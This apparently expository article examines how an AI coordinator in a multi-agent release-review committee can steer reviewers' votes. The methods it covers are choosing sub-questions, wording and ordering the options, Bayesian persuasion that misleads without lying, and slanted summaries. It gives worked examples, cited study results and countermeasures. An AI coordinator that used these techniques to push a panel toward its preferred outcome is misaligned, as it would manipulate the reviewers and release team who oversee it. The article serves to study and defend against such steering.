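If the list contains more than one real question, full immunity is unrealistic because the only rules that have it either always adopt one particular voter's answers or give the same answers whatever the voters think.

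Basic immunity is sometimes practical. For the release, the group could accept a requirement only if every reviewer accepts it. It would then call the release safe only if all three reviewers thought so, whether the coordinator asked about the whole or the two parts. However, one mistaken reviewer could block a good release. This defence also fails if the coordinator can split "either the automated suite or the manual checks" into separate questions, since all the reviewers might accept that one of the two was sound without agreeing on which. For more tightly linked questions, such as how three or more options compare, any rule that has basic immunity and respects complete agreement makes one voter a dictator.

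Focal immunity would prevent five reviewers who all think a release unsafe from collectively declaring it safe. A group could achieve it by adopting all the answers of the reviewer whose answers are closest to the others'. But the choice of questions on the list would still affect the result when reviewers disagree. In the original table, the security reviewer is closest if the program compares answers on the two parts, but all three reviewers tie if it also compares their answers on the whole. Requiring basic immunity, focal immunity and respect for complete agreement leads to dictatorship for almost every list. The exceptions are lists that have at most two questions or form a scale, such as whether a bug will affect at most 1%, 5% or 10% of users.

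Since immunity requires such large sacrifices, a more practical defence is to fix the sub-questions before anyone knows the reviewers' answers. This suits routine release checks, but it is harder to do for the jobs where orchestrators are most useful, which are those whose subtasks a designer cannot list in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends letting the model split the work in such cases.

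### The case for voting on the parts

Splitting a question is often the better way to answer it. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the two procedures, assuming there is a correct answer. In their model, each voter judges each part correctly with the same probability, independently of the other part and the other voters. If that probability is 0.8 for each of three reviewers, and each requirement holds in half of all releases, independently of the other, their formulas give the following chances of a correct decision.

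| State of the release | Voting on the parts | Voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Both requirements hold | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One fails | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Both fail | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Average over all releases | 90.1% | 89.1% |

When reviewers vote on the whole question, their mistakes can still lead to the right answer. If the tests are invalid but found nothing dangerous, a reviewer who gets both facts wrong still correctly answers "not safe". Premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons, which it does here 80.3% of the time against 70.5%. It is usually better overall too, but not for small groups of weak judges when the whole claim is seldom true. If the reviewers' accuracy falls to 0.6, premise-based voting averages 71.0% and voting on the whole question averages 73.4%.

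The advantage of splitting is clearer in larger groups. A reviewer who is right about each part with probability 0.6 is right about both only 36% of the time. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right about each part, but a single vote on the whole question would almost certainly reject a safe release.

The right procedure for a safety check depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on overall accuracy. In the table, voting on the parts clears a release with one failed requirement 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the whole. A company that fears a dangerous release much more than a delay might reasonably vote on the whole, despite its lower overall accuracy. Bovens and Rabinowicz left open how such differences in harm affect the choice.

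Answers sampled from the same language model are often far from independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between such samples, and the samples often concentrate on one wrong answer. By its formula for effective group size, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, five samples are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.6 independent ones. Reviewers with different instructions may be less correlated, but a designer cannot assume that adding copies of a model will produce the benefits that Bovens and Rabinowicz calculated.

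Voting on parts also lets others see and challenge the reasons, an advantage that doesn't depend on independence. *OrchestraBench* (2026) illustrates this with 20 easy arithmetic tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every final answer right whether or not it split the task, but without splitting, its output contained only 37% of the intermediate results that a reviewer could check.

### Experiments on splitting by language models

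Recent experiments show that splitting a task can change a model's answers, although they don't test the voting paradox itself. The closest is *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which studied models judging whether evidence supports a claim. In one version, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict, while the evidence and final instructions stayed the same. This removed 17 one-sided verdicts that the instructions did not permit, but made judges wrongly call the evidence conflicting in 11 more cases. Three of the four judges became less willing to take a side. The extra step mostly made judges more likely to answer "conflicting" rather than better at telling the cases apart, so a coordinator could use it to push verdicts in that direction.

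Whether splitting improves accuracy depends on the task. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that checked an answer piece by piece with judges that assessed it as a whole. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with long lists of answers, judging the whole was 1.75 to 7 percentage points more accurate. On another dataset, judging piece by piece was at least as accurate as judging the whole for every model.

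Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, kept the sub-questions fixed and varied how an orchestrator divided them among workers. The workers had to determine the tax on 40 invented cross-border sales, each with a known correct answer, and every case was run five times. One worker handling all five sub-questions was right 72% of the time, five specialised workers were right 77% of the time, and two intermediate arrangements each reached 83%. Their lead over the five workers was smaller than the margin Santos had set in advance, so the best degree of splitting remains uncertain.

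Santos also inserted a single false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most in those that divided the work most finely. This fits the concern that early answers bind later ones, because the final tax decision depends on all the previous steps. However, this test measures how an error spreads, whereas List's result applies even when nobody makes an error.

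These studies all concern accuracy or the verdict of a single judge. No published experiment appears to have given a coordinator a preferred outcome, let it choose the sub-questions for a fixed panel of reviewers, and measured how often the panel's decision changed. Developers could collect much of the relevant data by asking every reviewer both the sub-questions and the overall question, then having a program work out the panel's decision from each set of answers. If the two decisions differ, the program can send the full table of answers to the release team so that the coordinator does not choose which result to report.

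## Wording the options and ordering them on the page

After a group has settled its options, questions and voting rule, somebody still has to write the ballot. Framing means presenting the same facts or options with different wording, emphasis or order. Wording can change voters' preferences, so an option that is the Condorcet winner under one description may not be under another.

### The same outcomes in different words

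The best-known demonstration that wording can change a choice is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students were asked to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although the outcomes were the same. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

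Tversky and Kahneman explained this framing effect by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with each further life counting for less. Saving 200 people for certain then feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so people tend to choose the certain option. When the wording shifts the reference point so that the same outcomes are losses, a certain loss of 400 feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, and people tend to choose the gamble. A coordinator could accurately describe a rollback as either saving 200 of 600 customer accounts or losing 400 of them.

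Putting two decisions on one page or on separate pages also frames them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% made the opposite choices, which are better. Together, those give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular choices give the same chances of winning $240 and losing $760. When 86 other people saw the outcomes of each combination already added up, all of them chose the better one.

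Later work supports the basic effect, but its size varies. *CogBias* (2026) cites Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis for a robust effect of moderate size, but the meta-analysis also found that the size depends on how the experimenter designs the task. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) cites a study of California ballot initiatives in which framing changed support for little-known proposals, but vigorous campaigning greatly weakened the effect. It also cites experiments by Jean-François Bonnefon in which framing the question positively or negatively reversed people's preferences between ways of combining judgments. A coordinator might therefore use wording to win support for voting on the parts of a question instead of the whole.

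### Framing in language models

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four scenarios like the disease problem, each worded once as gains and once as losses. Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards with details about the options. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe choices fell when the wording changed from gains to losses.

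| Model | No cards | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

More information usually reduced the effect of wording but did not eliminate it. Some of the reduction may be an artefact, since most of the cards counted against the gamble and so gave models a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two cards.

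These models are older and answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise another 2026 study, in which Ge and colleagues compared 20 models on risky choices. In the configurations tested, framing affected the conversational models' choices but not those of the reasoning models. A committee of current reasoning models may therefore show much smaller gaps than those in the table, at least on problems this simple.

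When models can say that they are unsure, framing often moves them into or out of that answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared seven models on high-stakes requests for advice that worded the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed in 32% of 6,644 matched cases. In 92% of those changes, loss wording turned "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain". This could decide a committee vote. If a release needs three yes votes out of five, it loses a yes vote whether a reviewer moves from yes to uncertain or from yes to no.

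### One threshold vote in two wordings

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests framing in something closer to a group decision. Each participant chooses A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of the participants choose B. Everyone therefore survives if all choose A or if at least half choose B.

The individual version of the prompt tells the model that it will survive if it chooses A, and that it will die if it chooses B and less than 50% of people do the same. The collective version tells it that if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Wang and Zhang gave each version 20 times to each of 82 models from 11 families, starting a new session each time and instructing the model to answer only "A" or "B". Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual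 version and 68.8% with the collective one.

| Family | Models | Chose B, individual version | Chose B, collective version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | 85 |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% | 84 |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% | 80 |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | 71 |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | 66 |
| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% | 65 |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 62 |
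| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% | 42 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | 10 |

The percentages understate the effect because they count refusals and unclear replies as not choosing B. Claude models gave no usable answer in about a quarter of trials, but when they did choose, they always chose A with the individual version and B with the collective one. DeepSeek's difference is not statistically significant and comes from only three models.

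The two versions are not equivalent at an exact tie. The individual version implies that people who chose B survive, while the collective version has no rule for that case. Wang and Zhang assume that everyone survives a tie when they check whether the versions are equivalent. This difference is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the individual version puts the question to every living human, and an exact tie among billions of people is very improbable.

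What each version makes obvious matters more. The individual version states that A is safe, but leaves the reader to work out that a majority for B would save everybody. The collective version does the reverse. A model that must reply with a single letter is unlikely to work out the missing half unless it reasons beforehand. From the individual to the collective version, the share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25% in trials with visible reasoning, and from 5% to 81% in the others. However, Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random, so differences between the models could account for some of this contrast.

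The number of trials also makes the evidence look broader than it is. At the low randomness setting Wang and Zhang used, 20 answers from one model are nearly copies of each other, and all 3,280 responses concern a single pair of prompts. Other wordings might produce a much smaller gap. The experiment shows that switching between two largely equivalent descriptions can reverse the answers of most model families, but it doesn't show how large the effect typically is. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation makes models more sensitive to framing, but they could not test this because their models did not communicate with each other.

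### Why more votes do not cancel a shared frame

Asking more voters is a common way to make a decision more reliable. It works when voters make different mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. It doesn't correct for a frame that every voter reads, because the frame pushes them all in the same direction.

Suppose one wording gives each voter a 45% chance of voting for release and another gives each a 55% chance. With an odd number $n$ of voters and a probability $p$ for each, the chance of a majority for release is

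$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which gives the following results.

| Voters | Chance of release, first wording | Chance of release, second wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10 |
| 5 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 19 |
| 11 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 27 |
| 101 | 15.6% | 84.4% | 69 |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9 |

The last column shows the coordinator effect in percentage points if a coordinator that leans toward release uses one wording and a coordinator that leans against it uses the other. The change in wording moves the average voter from one side of 50% to the other, and the majority follows the average voter more reliably in bigger groups.

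This calculation, like the earlier one for five reviewers, assumes that the votes are independent once the wording is fixed. Keeping the voters apart, as Wang and Zhang did, helps make them independent, so it does not protect against a shared frame. But at a correlation of 0.53, the lowest figure in the previous section for samples from one model, 101 votes are equivalent to about two independent ones, and the difference would stay close to 10 points.

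Adding voters reduces the effect when the average voter favors the same option under both wordings. If each voter has a 70% chance of choosing that option under one wording and an 80% chance under the other, the difference in its chance of winning falls from 10 points with one voter to about 7 with 11, and almost vanishes with 101. Wording can therefore strongly affect a large group's decision on a close question, but has little effect when there is a clear majority.

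### How order changes an approval vote

In approval voting, each voter approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou study approval voting when voters see the options one at a time and judge each against the earlier ones. A voter approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than every acceptable option already seen, and cannot later withdraw an approval. The best option seen so far acts as an anchor, as a number can when a facilitator repeats it to a group.

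Their example has five voters and two options, such as releasing to a few users or holding. Two voters prefer the release and three prefer to hold, but all five find both acceptable.

| What reviewers see first | Approvals for release | Approvals for hold | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own favourite | 2 | 3 | Hold |
| Release | 5 | 3 | Release |
| Hold | 2 | 5 | Hold |

When the release is listed first, the two reviewers who prefer it approve nothing else. The other three approve it because they find it acceptable, then approve holding because they prefer it. The release wins by five approvals to three, even though most reviewers would rather hold. Nobody has voted strategically or changed their preference.

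Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that reordering the options for a single voter can change the outcome under every approval-based rule, unless the rule is constant, meaning that it picks the same winners whatever the voters approve. Their proof takes two sets of ballots that lead to different results and turns one set into the other, one ballot at a time. At some step, changing one voter's ballot must change the result. If that voter's old and new ballots have no option in common, a third ballot that approves everything on either must lead to a different result from at least one of them. Either way, there are two ballots that share an option but lead to different results. A voter who likes the shared option best and finds everything acceptable would cast one of these ballots after seeing the options in one order and the other after seeing them in another, so reordering the list for this voter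 changes the outcome.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Under approval voting, order makes no difference if more voters rank one option first than find any other option acceptable. For example, if four of five reviewers rank holding first and no other option is acceptable to more than three, holding always wins. But whenever at least two options are acceptable to everyone, some change of order will alter the set of winners. A coordinator that narrows the list to options everyone finds acceptable may look considerate, but it also makes the result depend on their order.

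A coordinator needs some information to exploit this deliberately. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou count an order as a safe manipulation if it never gives the planner a worse result than another order would, and sometimes gives a better one. Under approval voting, a planner who knows nothing about the voters has no such order, but knowing how many voters find each option acceptable can be enough. For example, if the coordinator's favourite is acceptable to all the reviewers and every other option is acceptable to all but one, the coordinator can show its favourite first to everybody. The favourite then gets every reviewer's approval, and no other option can match it. In other cases, knowing how many voters rank each option first is enough. A coordinator that has read the reviews knows at least these numbers.

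The approval rule is assumed rather than measured. According to Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, the closest evidence for it is a 2025 study by Radbruch and Schiprowski, in which evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they had seen were better. A language model often receives the whole list in one prompt, so it may judge the options quite differently.

### Position effects in current models

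Earlier language models could be very sensitive to the order of options. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that found performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85% from reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions. The gaps in recent results are mostly much smaller.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the narrator's action in short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. To check for order effects, they gave each model each story 33 times, 21 in one order and 12 with the options reversed. In 82.7% of story-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. Models were only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose an option when it came first, and it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict.

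One exception was gpt-5-mini. In follow-up questions, it favoured the first option by up to 15.8 points when it could reply freely, but the last option by up to 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. The answer format can therefore change even the direction of a model's position bias, so a designer cannot measure the bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

The order of options has a similarly small effect on rankings. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank five answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, shuffling the answers each time. If position had no effect, each position would hold the top-ranked answer 20% of the time. The actual figures ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, and the correlation between an answer's position and its final rank was 0.047.

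A small average effect can still hide changes in individual decisions. The study of the Korean model rotated the answer options on a social bias test through each position. Using a fixed order misstated the model's overall refusal rate by only 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and declining when the options moved. A committee that votes once on a release makes a single decision, so the order of the options could change the outcome even if the average effect is small.

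Reordering the options mostly changes close decisions. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that order mostly affects which of a few top-ranked options a model picks, and that it changes the answer more often when the model is uncertain. Longer lists make models less certain, so their answers change more often. A coordinator is therefore unlikely to rescue an unpopular option by reordering the list, but could plausibly settle a near-tie. If 11 independent voters are each equally likely to choose either of two options, making each voter two percentage points more likely to choose one of them raises that option's chance of winning by about five points.

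People may be more susceptible. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), human judges of debates were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

### Randomising the order

If a program outside the coordinator's control shuffles the options, the coordinator can no longer use order to favour one of them, but the order may still decide the result. Suppose the five reviewers in the approval vote all see the same randomly chosen order. Holding, which most of them prefer, wins only half the time, depending on the order drawn, even though the coordinator effect of ordering is zero.

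Drawing a separate random order for each reviewer works better. Each reviewer always approves their favourite and approves the other option only if it comes first, so holding wins outright 50% of the time, ties 31% and loses 19%. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou point out that random procedures can raise concerns about transparency, uniformity and legitimacy in elections, and that a group may want a result it can trust in every case, not just on average. With a committee of AI agents, the program can go further than a single random draw. It can show the list to several fresh copies of each reviewer, rotating it so that every option appears once in every position, and then combine the answers.

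Shuffling also leaves any preference for particular labels in place. It spreads the benefit among the options over many votes, but in any single vote one option still has the favoured label. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 43 models in which a bias towards the label "A" persisted when the order of options was random. Neither telling the models that the order was random nor asking them to reason step by step eliminated the bias. Huang and Zhang found no letter effect in their newer models, so the problem may depend on the model and the task.

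A fresh copy of each reviewer could also judge each option alone. *Consider, Then Choose* uses this method to measure a model's view of each option, because no ordering can affect the answer. But separate judgments can lose the comparison that the group needs. In the approval example, all five reviewers would approve both options, and the vote would tie at five each. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no could preserve more information if the reviewers use the scale consistently.

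None of these methods changes the wording. If the coordinator calls a bug a "known minor issue", the phrase has the same slant wherever it appears on the page.

### Pairing opposite wordings

The corresponding remedy for wording is to ask the question in opposite ways, such as "Is the release safe?" and "Is the release unsafe?", or to describe the outcomes once as gains and once as losses. A program can assign the two versions to voters at random. In the example where the wordings produce 45% and 55% support, average support becomes 50% and the coordinator gains nothing by preferring one wording, but the result is close to a coin toss. If the voters' preference depends on the description, balancing the descriptions doesn't reveal a more genuine one.

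Giving every voter both versions and looking for changed answers is often more useful. This is awkward with people, who remember the first version, but easy with language models, since a program can give each version to a fresh copy. If three of five reviewers change their votes when the wording changes, the release team should know that before it relies on the tally.

Averaging the two answers can also leave some bias behind. Suppose a model leans towards "no" by 10 percentage points on any question. If it would otherwise call a release safe half the time, it says "yes" 40% of the time when asked whether the release is safe, and 40% of the time when asked whether it is unsafe. The second figure implies "safe" 60% of the time, so the average is 50%, which is correct. If the model would otherwise call the release safe 95% of the time, it says "yes" to the first question 85% of the time. Its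 "yes" answers to the second question can only fall from 5% to zero, which implies "safe" 100% of the time. The average is then 92.5%, which is 2.5 points too low.

Huang and Zhang found that, before any pushback, the models' bias towards yes or no was at most 6.6 points on the moral stories. After a user disputed an answer, this bias often moved towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points for one model. A balance that works for an initial vote may therefore fail after someone challenges the voters.

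Paired wordings also cancel only the effects that differ between the two versions, not a slant that both share. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that halved the risk of disease. People found it more attractive when it was described as complete protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than as protection in half of all cases. If a coordinator used the two-strain description in both a "lives saved" and a "lives lost" version, comparing the versions would not reveal its influence. As with sub-questions, designers can fix both versions in advance for routine decisions. But a new bug needs a new description, and if the coordinator writes it while summarising the reviews, the same slant can enter both versions of the ballot.

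## Summarising and passing on information

A fairly worded ballot doesn't help voters much if everything they know about the options comes through the coordinator. Economists have shown that a coordinator can steer voters even when they know which option it favours and correctly discount what it tells them.

### Persuading voters who know the rule

Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by offering incentives or making an action easier. The persuasion is Bayesian if the people deciding understand how the information came about and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the theory with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, and its numbers are easy to apply to the release.

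Suppose that 30% of releases are good, and that every reviewer approves a release if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The coordinator wants every release approved. Before seeing any evidence, it commits to a rule that the reviewers know. It will recommend every good release, and each bad one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 releases, this gives the following numbers:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
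|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not recommended | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A recommended release has an even chance of being good, so the reviewers approve it. They approve 60 releases even though they know that only 30 are good and that the coordinator designed the rule to win approvals. They would approve none with no information and 30 with full information.

No other rule does better. Under Bayes's rule, the reviewers' beliefs, averaged over all the reports they might receive, must equal the probability they started with. If that probability is $p$ and they approve only at a belief of $t$ or more, with $p < t$, then

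$$P(\text{approval}) \le \frac{p}{t}$$

which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. To reach this limit, the coordinator has to leave the reviewers certain that a release is bad whenever they reject it, and exactly undecided whenever they approve. For more complicated decisions, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. The height of that curve at the starting belief is the most the sender can get.

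With these recommendations, the reviewers judge 70 out of 100 releases correctly, the same number as if they rejected everything. A coordinator that leaned against releasing could get every release rejected without telling them anything useful, so the coordinator effect is 0.6.

The coordinator can steer the decision without saying anything false. In the original story, the prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results fully and honestly. A coordinator could likewise choose a test that every good release and three in seven bad ones would pass, then truthfully report whether the release passed.

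### Voters with different interests

Suppose three reviewers must be 40%, 50% and 70% confident that a release is good before they approve it. Under majority rule, the coordinator needs only the first two, so it can still get up to 60% of releases approved. If approval must be unanimous, it also has to convince the strictest reviewer, and it can get at most 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, approved. The share of approved releases that are bad falls from 50% to 30%.

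Reviewers may also disagree about which releases they want. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that under any rule short of unanimity, a sender can exploit this disagreement by designing reports that win over different majorities. Under a simple majority rule, most voters may be worse off than if the sender had told them nothing. This cannot happen to someone who decides alone, because that person can always ignore the information.

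In a simple example, every release has a fault in security, performance or documentation, each with equal probability. If the group releases, the reviewer for the faulty area loses 3 points and the other two gain 1 point each, while holding gives everyone zero. With no further information, each reviewer expects to lose a third of a point from a release, $(1+1-3)/3$, so all three vote to hold. If the coordinator truthfully announces which area has the fault, the other two reviewers vote to release. Every release then passes by two votes to one, and the announcement leaves all three worse off, since each loses a third of a point on average instead of getting zero. Under unanimity, the reviewer for the faulty area would block every release. Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which a majority of voters would prefer a stricter voting rule because it forces the sender to provide more information.

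### Commitment and checking the source

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or hide a result after learning it. A language-model coordinator with a fixed prompt fits this assumption fairly well. The prompt and the model determine how likely each report is for any given evidence, and the team chooses both before the evidence arrives.

However, a fixed prompt helps the coordinator only if it makes the coordinator advise against 40 of the 70 bad releases. The reviewers also need to know this rule, perhaps from the coordinator's record. If the prompt instead instructs the coordinator to get every release approved, it will recommend everything, and reviewers who know this will ignore its recommendations. If reviewers wrongly took each recommendation as proof of quality, the coordinator could get all 100 releases approved. Publishing the prompt might therefore reduce approvals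 from 100 to 60, but not to the 30 that deserve approval.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender that follows its announced rule only some of the time and otherwise reports whatever it likes. In the release example, the coordinator can still get 60% of releases approved if it follows the rule at least four times in seven, because it can announce a stricter rule to make up for the times it doesn't follow it. Below that rate, too many bad releases are recommended, the reviewers stop believing the recommendations, and approvals fall to zero.

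If the reviewers can read the underlying evidence without effort, they approve only the 30 good releases. Access to the evidence also helps when reading it takes some effort. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for reading the evidence. Under the 3/7 rule, a recommended release has a 50% chance of being good, so checking it raises the reviewer's expected score from 0.5 to 0.9. To stop reviewers from checking, the coordinator would have to make its recommendations at least 90% reliable, which limits approvals to about 33%. This calculation assumes that each reviewer decides alone. In a committee, each might leave the reading to the others.

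### How often summaries change the framing

Most software coordinators follow no such plan, but their summaries still change what readers take from a text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested five families of models, which changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases and favoured the beginning of the text in 10.12%. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

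According to an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the sentiment of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews, 1,000 news interviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The share of reviews whose summary got a different label from the original ranged from 14.5% for one Llama model to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. At most 4% of any model's summaries turned a positive text into a negative one or the reverse. Most changes were to or from neutral, and some could come from inconsistent labelling.

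The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, which wouldn't obviously make anyone keener to buy, so the labels probably miss part of what influenced the buyers. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the researchers acknowledged that the purchase was a low-stakes decision but warned that the effect could be greater when more is at risk. The models are also old by now. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemma-3-27B among them.

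Asking a model to be neutral did not reliably reduce bias. In the earlier version, one Llama model was instructed to be unbiased, cover the whole text and keep its sentiment. The share of reviews with changed sentiment went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

Sentiment is only one kind of framing. Pastorino and Moosavi (2026), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, looked for any wording or selection that pushes the reader towards a particular interpretation. One human-written summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article called it "a growing scandal". Both could be accurate, but the word "scandal" also pushes the reader towards disapproval.

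They examined 15,499 short summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, and the researchers used expert labels for 320 summaries to correct the totals for the models' errors. By this measure, human writers framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Many of the larger models exceeded both figures. Systems trained further on the human-written summaries had rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower, so the tendency depends partly on training. The researchers compared the systems' summaries with human summaries, not with the articles, so some of the framing may come from the articles. The rates also don't show which way a summary leans, and a coordinator whose slants varied at random would give no option a consistent advantage.

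PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment that varied the political leaning of short accounts of historical events. Compared with Wikipedia's accounts, a chatbot's ordinary summaries moved readers' average opinion slightly in a liberal direction. When the researchers told the chatbot to use a liberal framing, liberals, moderates and conservatives all moved that way. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, suspects the summaries had an effect because the events were unfamiliar. Reviewers who have read only their own part of the evidence are similarly unfamiliar with the rest.

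### Decisions made from a summary

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether readers make the same decision from a summary as from its source. The sources were financial documents from 100 large US companies: 300 sections of quarterly reports in which managers discuss results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4-mini compressed each document into bullet points about 4% as long as the original. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged the company's prospects as bad, neutral or good, once from the full text and once from the summary.

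| | Quarterly reports | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed after rereading the full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Decision changed after reading a summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Decision changed after reading a summary told to keep caveats | 21.2% | 22.1% |

The first row shows how often the judging models' own decisions are inconsistent, so most of the changes in the second row come from the summaries. A summary could be fluent and factually plausible and still change the decision. To find out why, Lee and colleagues split the reports into single facts and sorted them into headline facts, context (such as caveats and comparisons) and routine text. Context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding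 the same number of routine or random facts.

Longer summaries did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with summaries of 5 to 40 bullet points, decisions still changed at well above the rereading rate at every length. Merging summaries from two models lowered the rate of changed decisions to 25.6% for the reports and 21.7% for the calls. The rate fell to just under 20% for both when an agent checked disagreements between two models' summaries against the source and kept the summary that the source supported better.

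Lee and colleagues compared four models that each summarised the same documents, and any two of them led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. This comparison is close to a test of whether changing the coordinator's model has an unintended influence on decisions. Some of the disagreement comes from the judges' own inconsistency, but a team that swaps one summarising model for another should expect some of its decisions to change, even if neither model is biased towards a particular outcome.

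A summary can change a decision for better or worse. In a commercial system for forecasting share prices, forecasts from ordinary summaries were about 12% less closely related to later returns than forecasts from the full documents, but forecasts from summaries that had passed the two-model check were 8.3% more closely related. A good summary can help a reader by removing distractions. The people deciding still need to know that the summary could have changed the result. The deciders in this study were models, so the rates for people may differ.

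As with a shared wording on the ballot, adding reviewers does little to correct a summary that they all read.

### Minority views and moderate ones

When a coordinator summarises what people think, it must also decide how much space to give each view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. The researchers trained a small model on 4,500 human assessments of summaries and used it to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

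The researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes got lower scores with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only about 0.001 lower. The two methods identified mostly different people, because those who thought their view was different often had a common opinion, and those with unusual arguments often didn't realise it.

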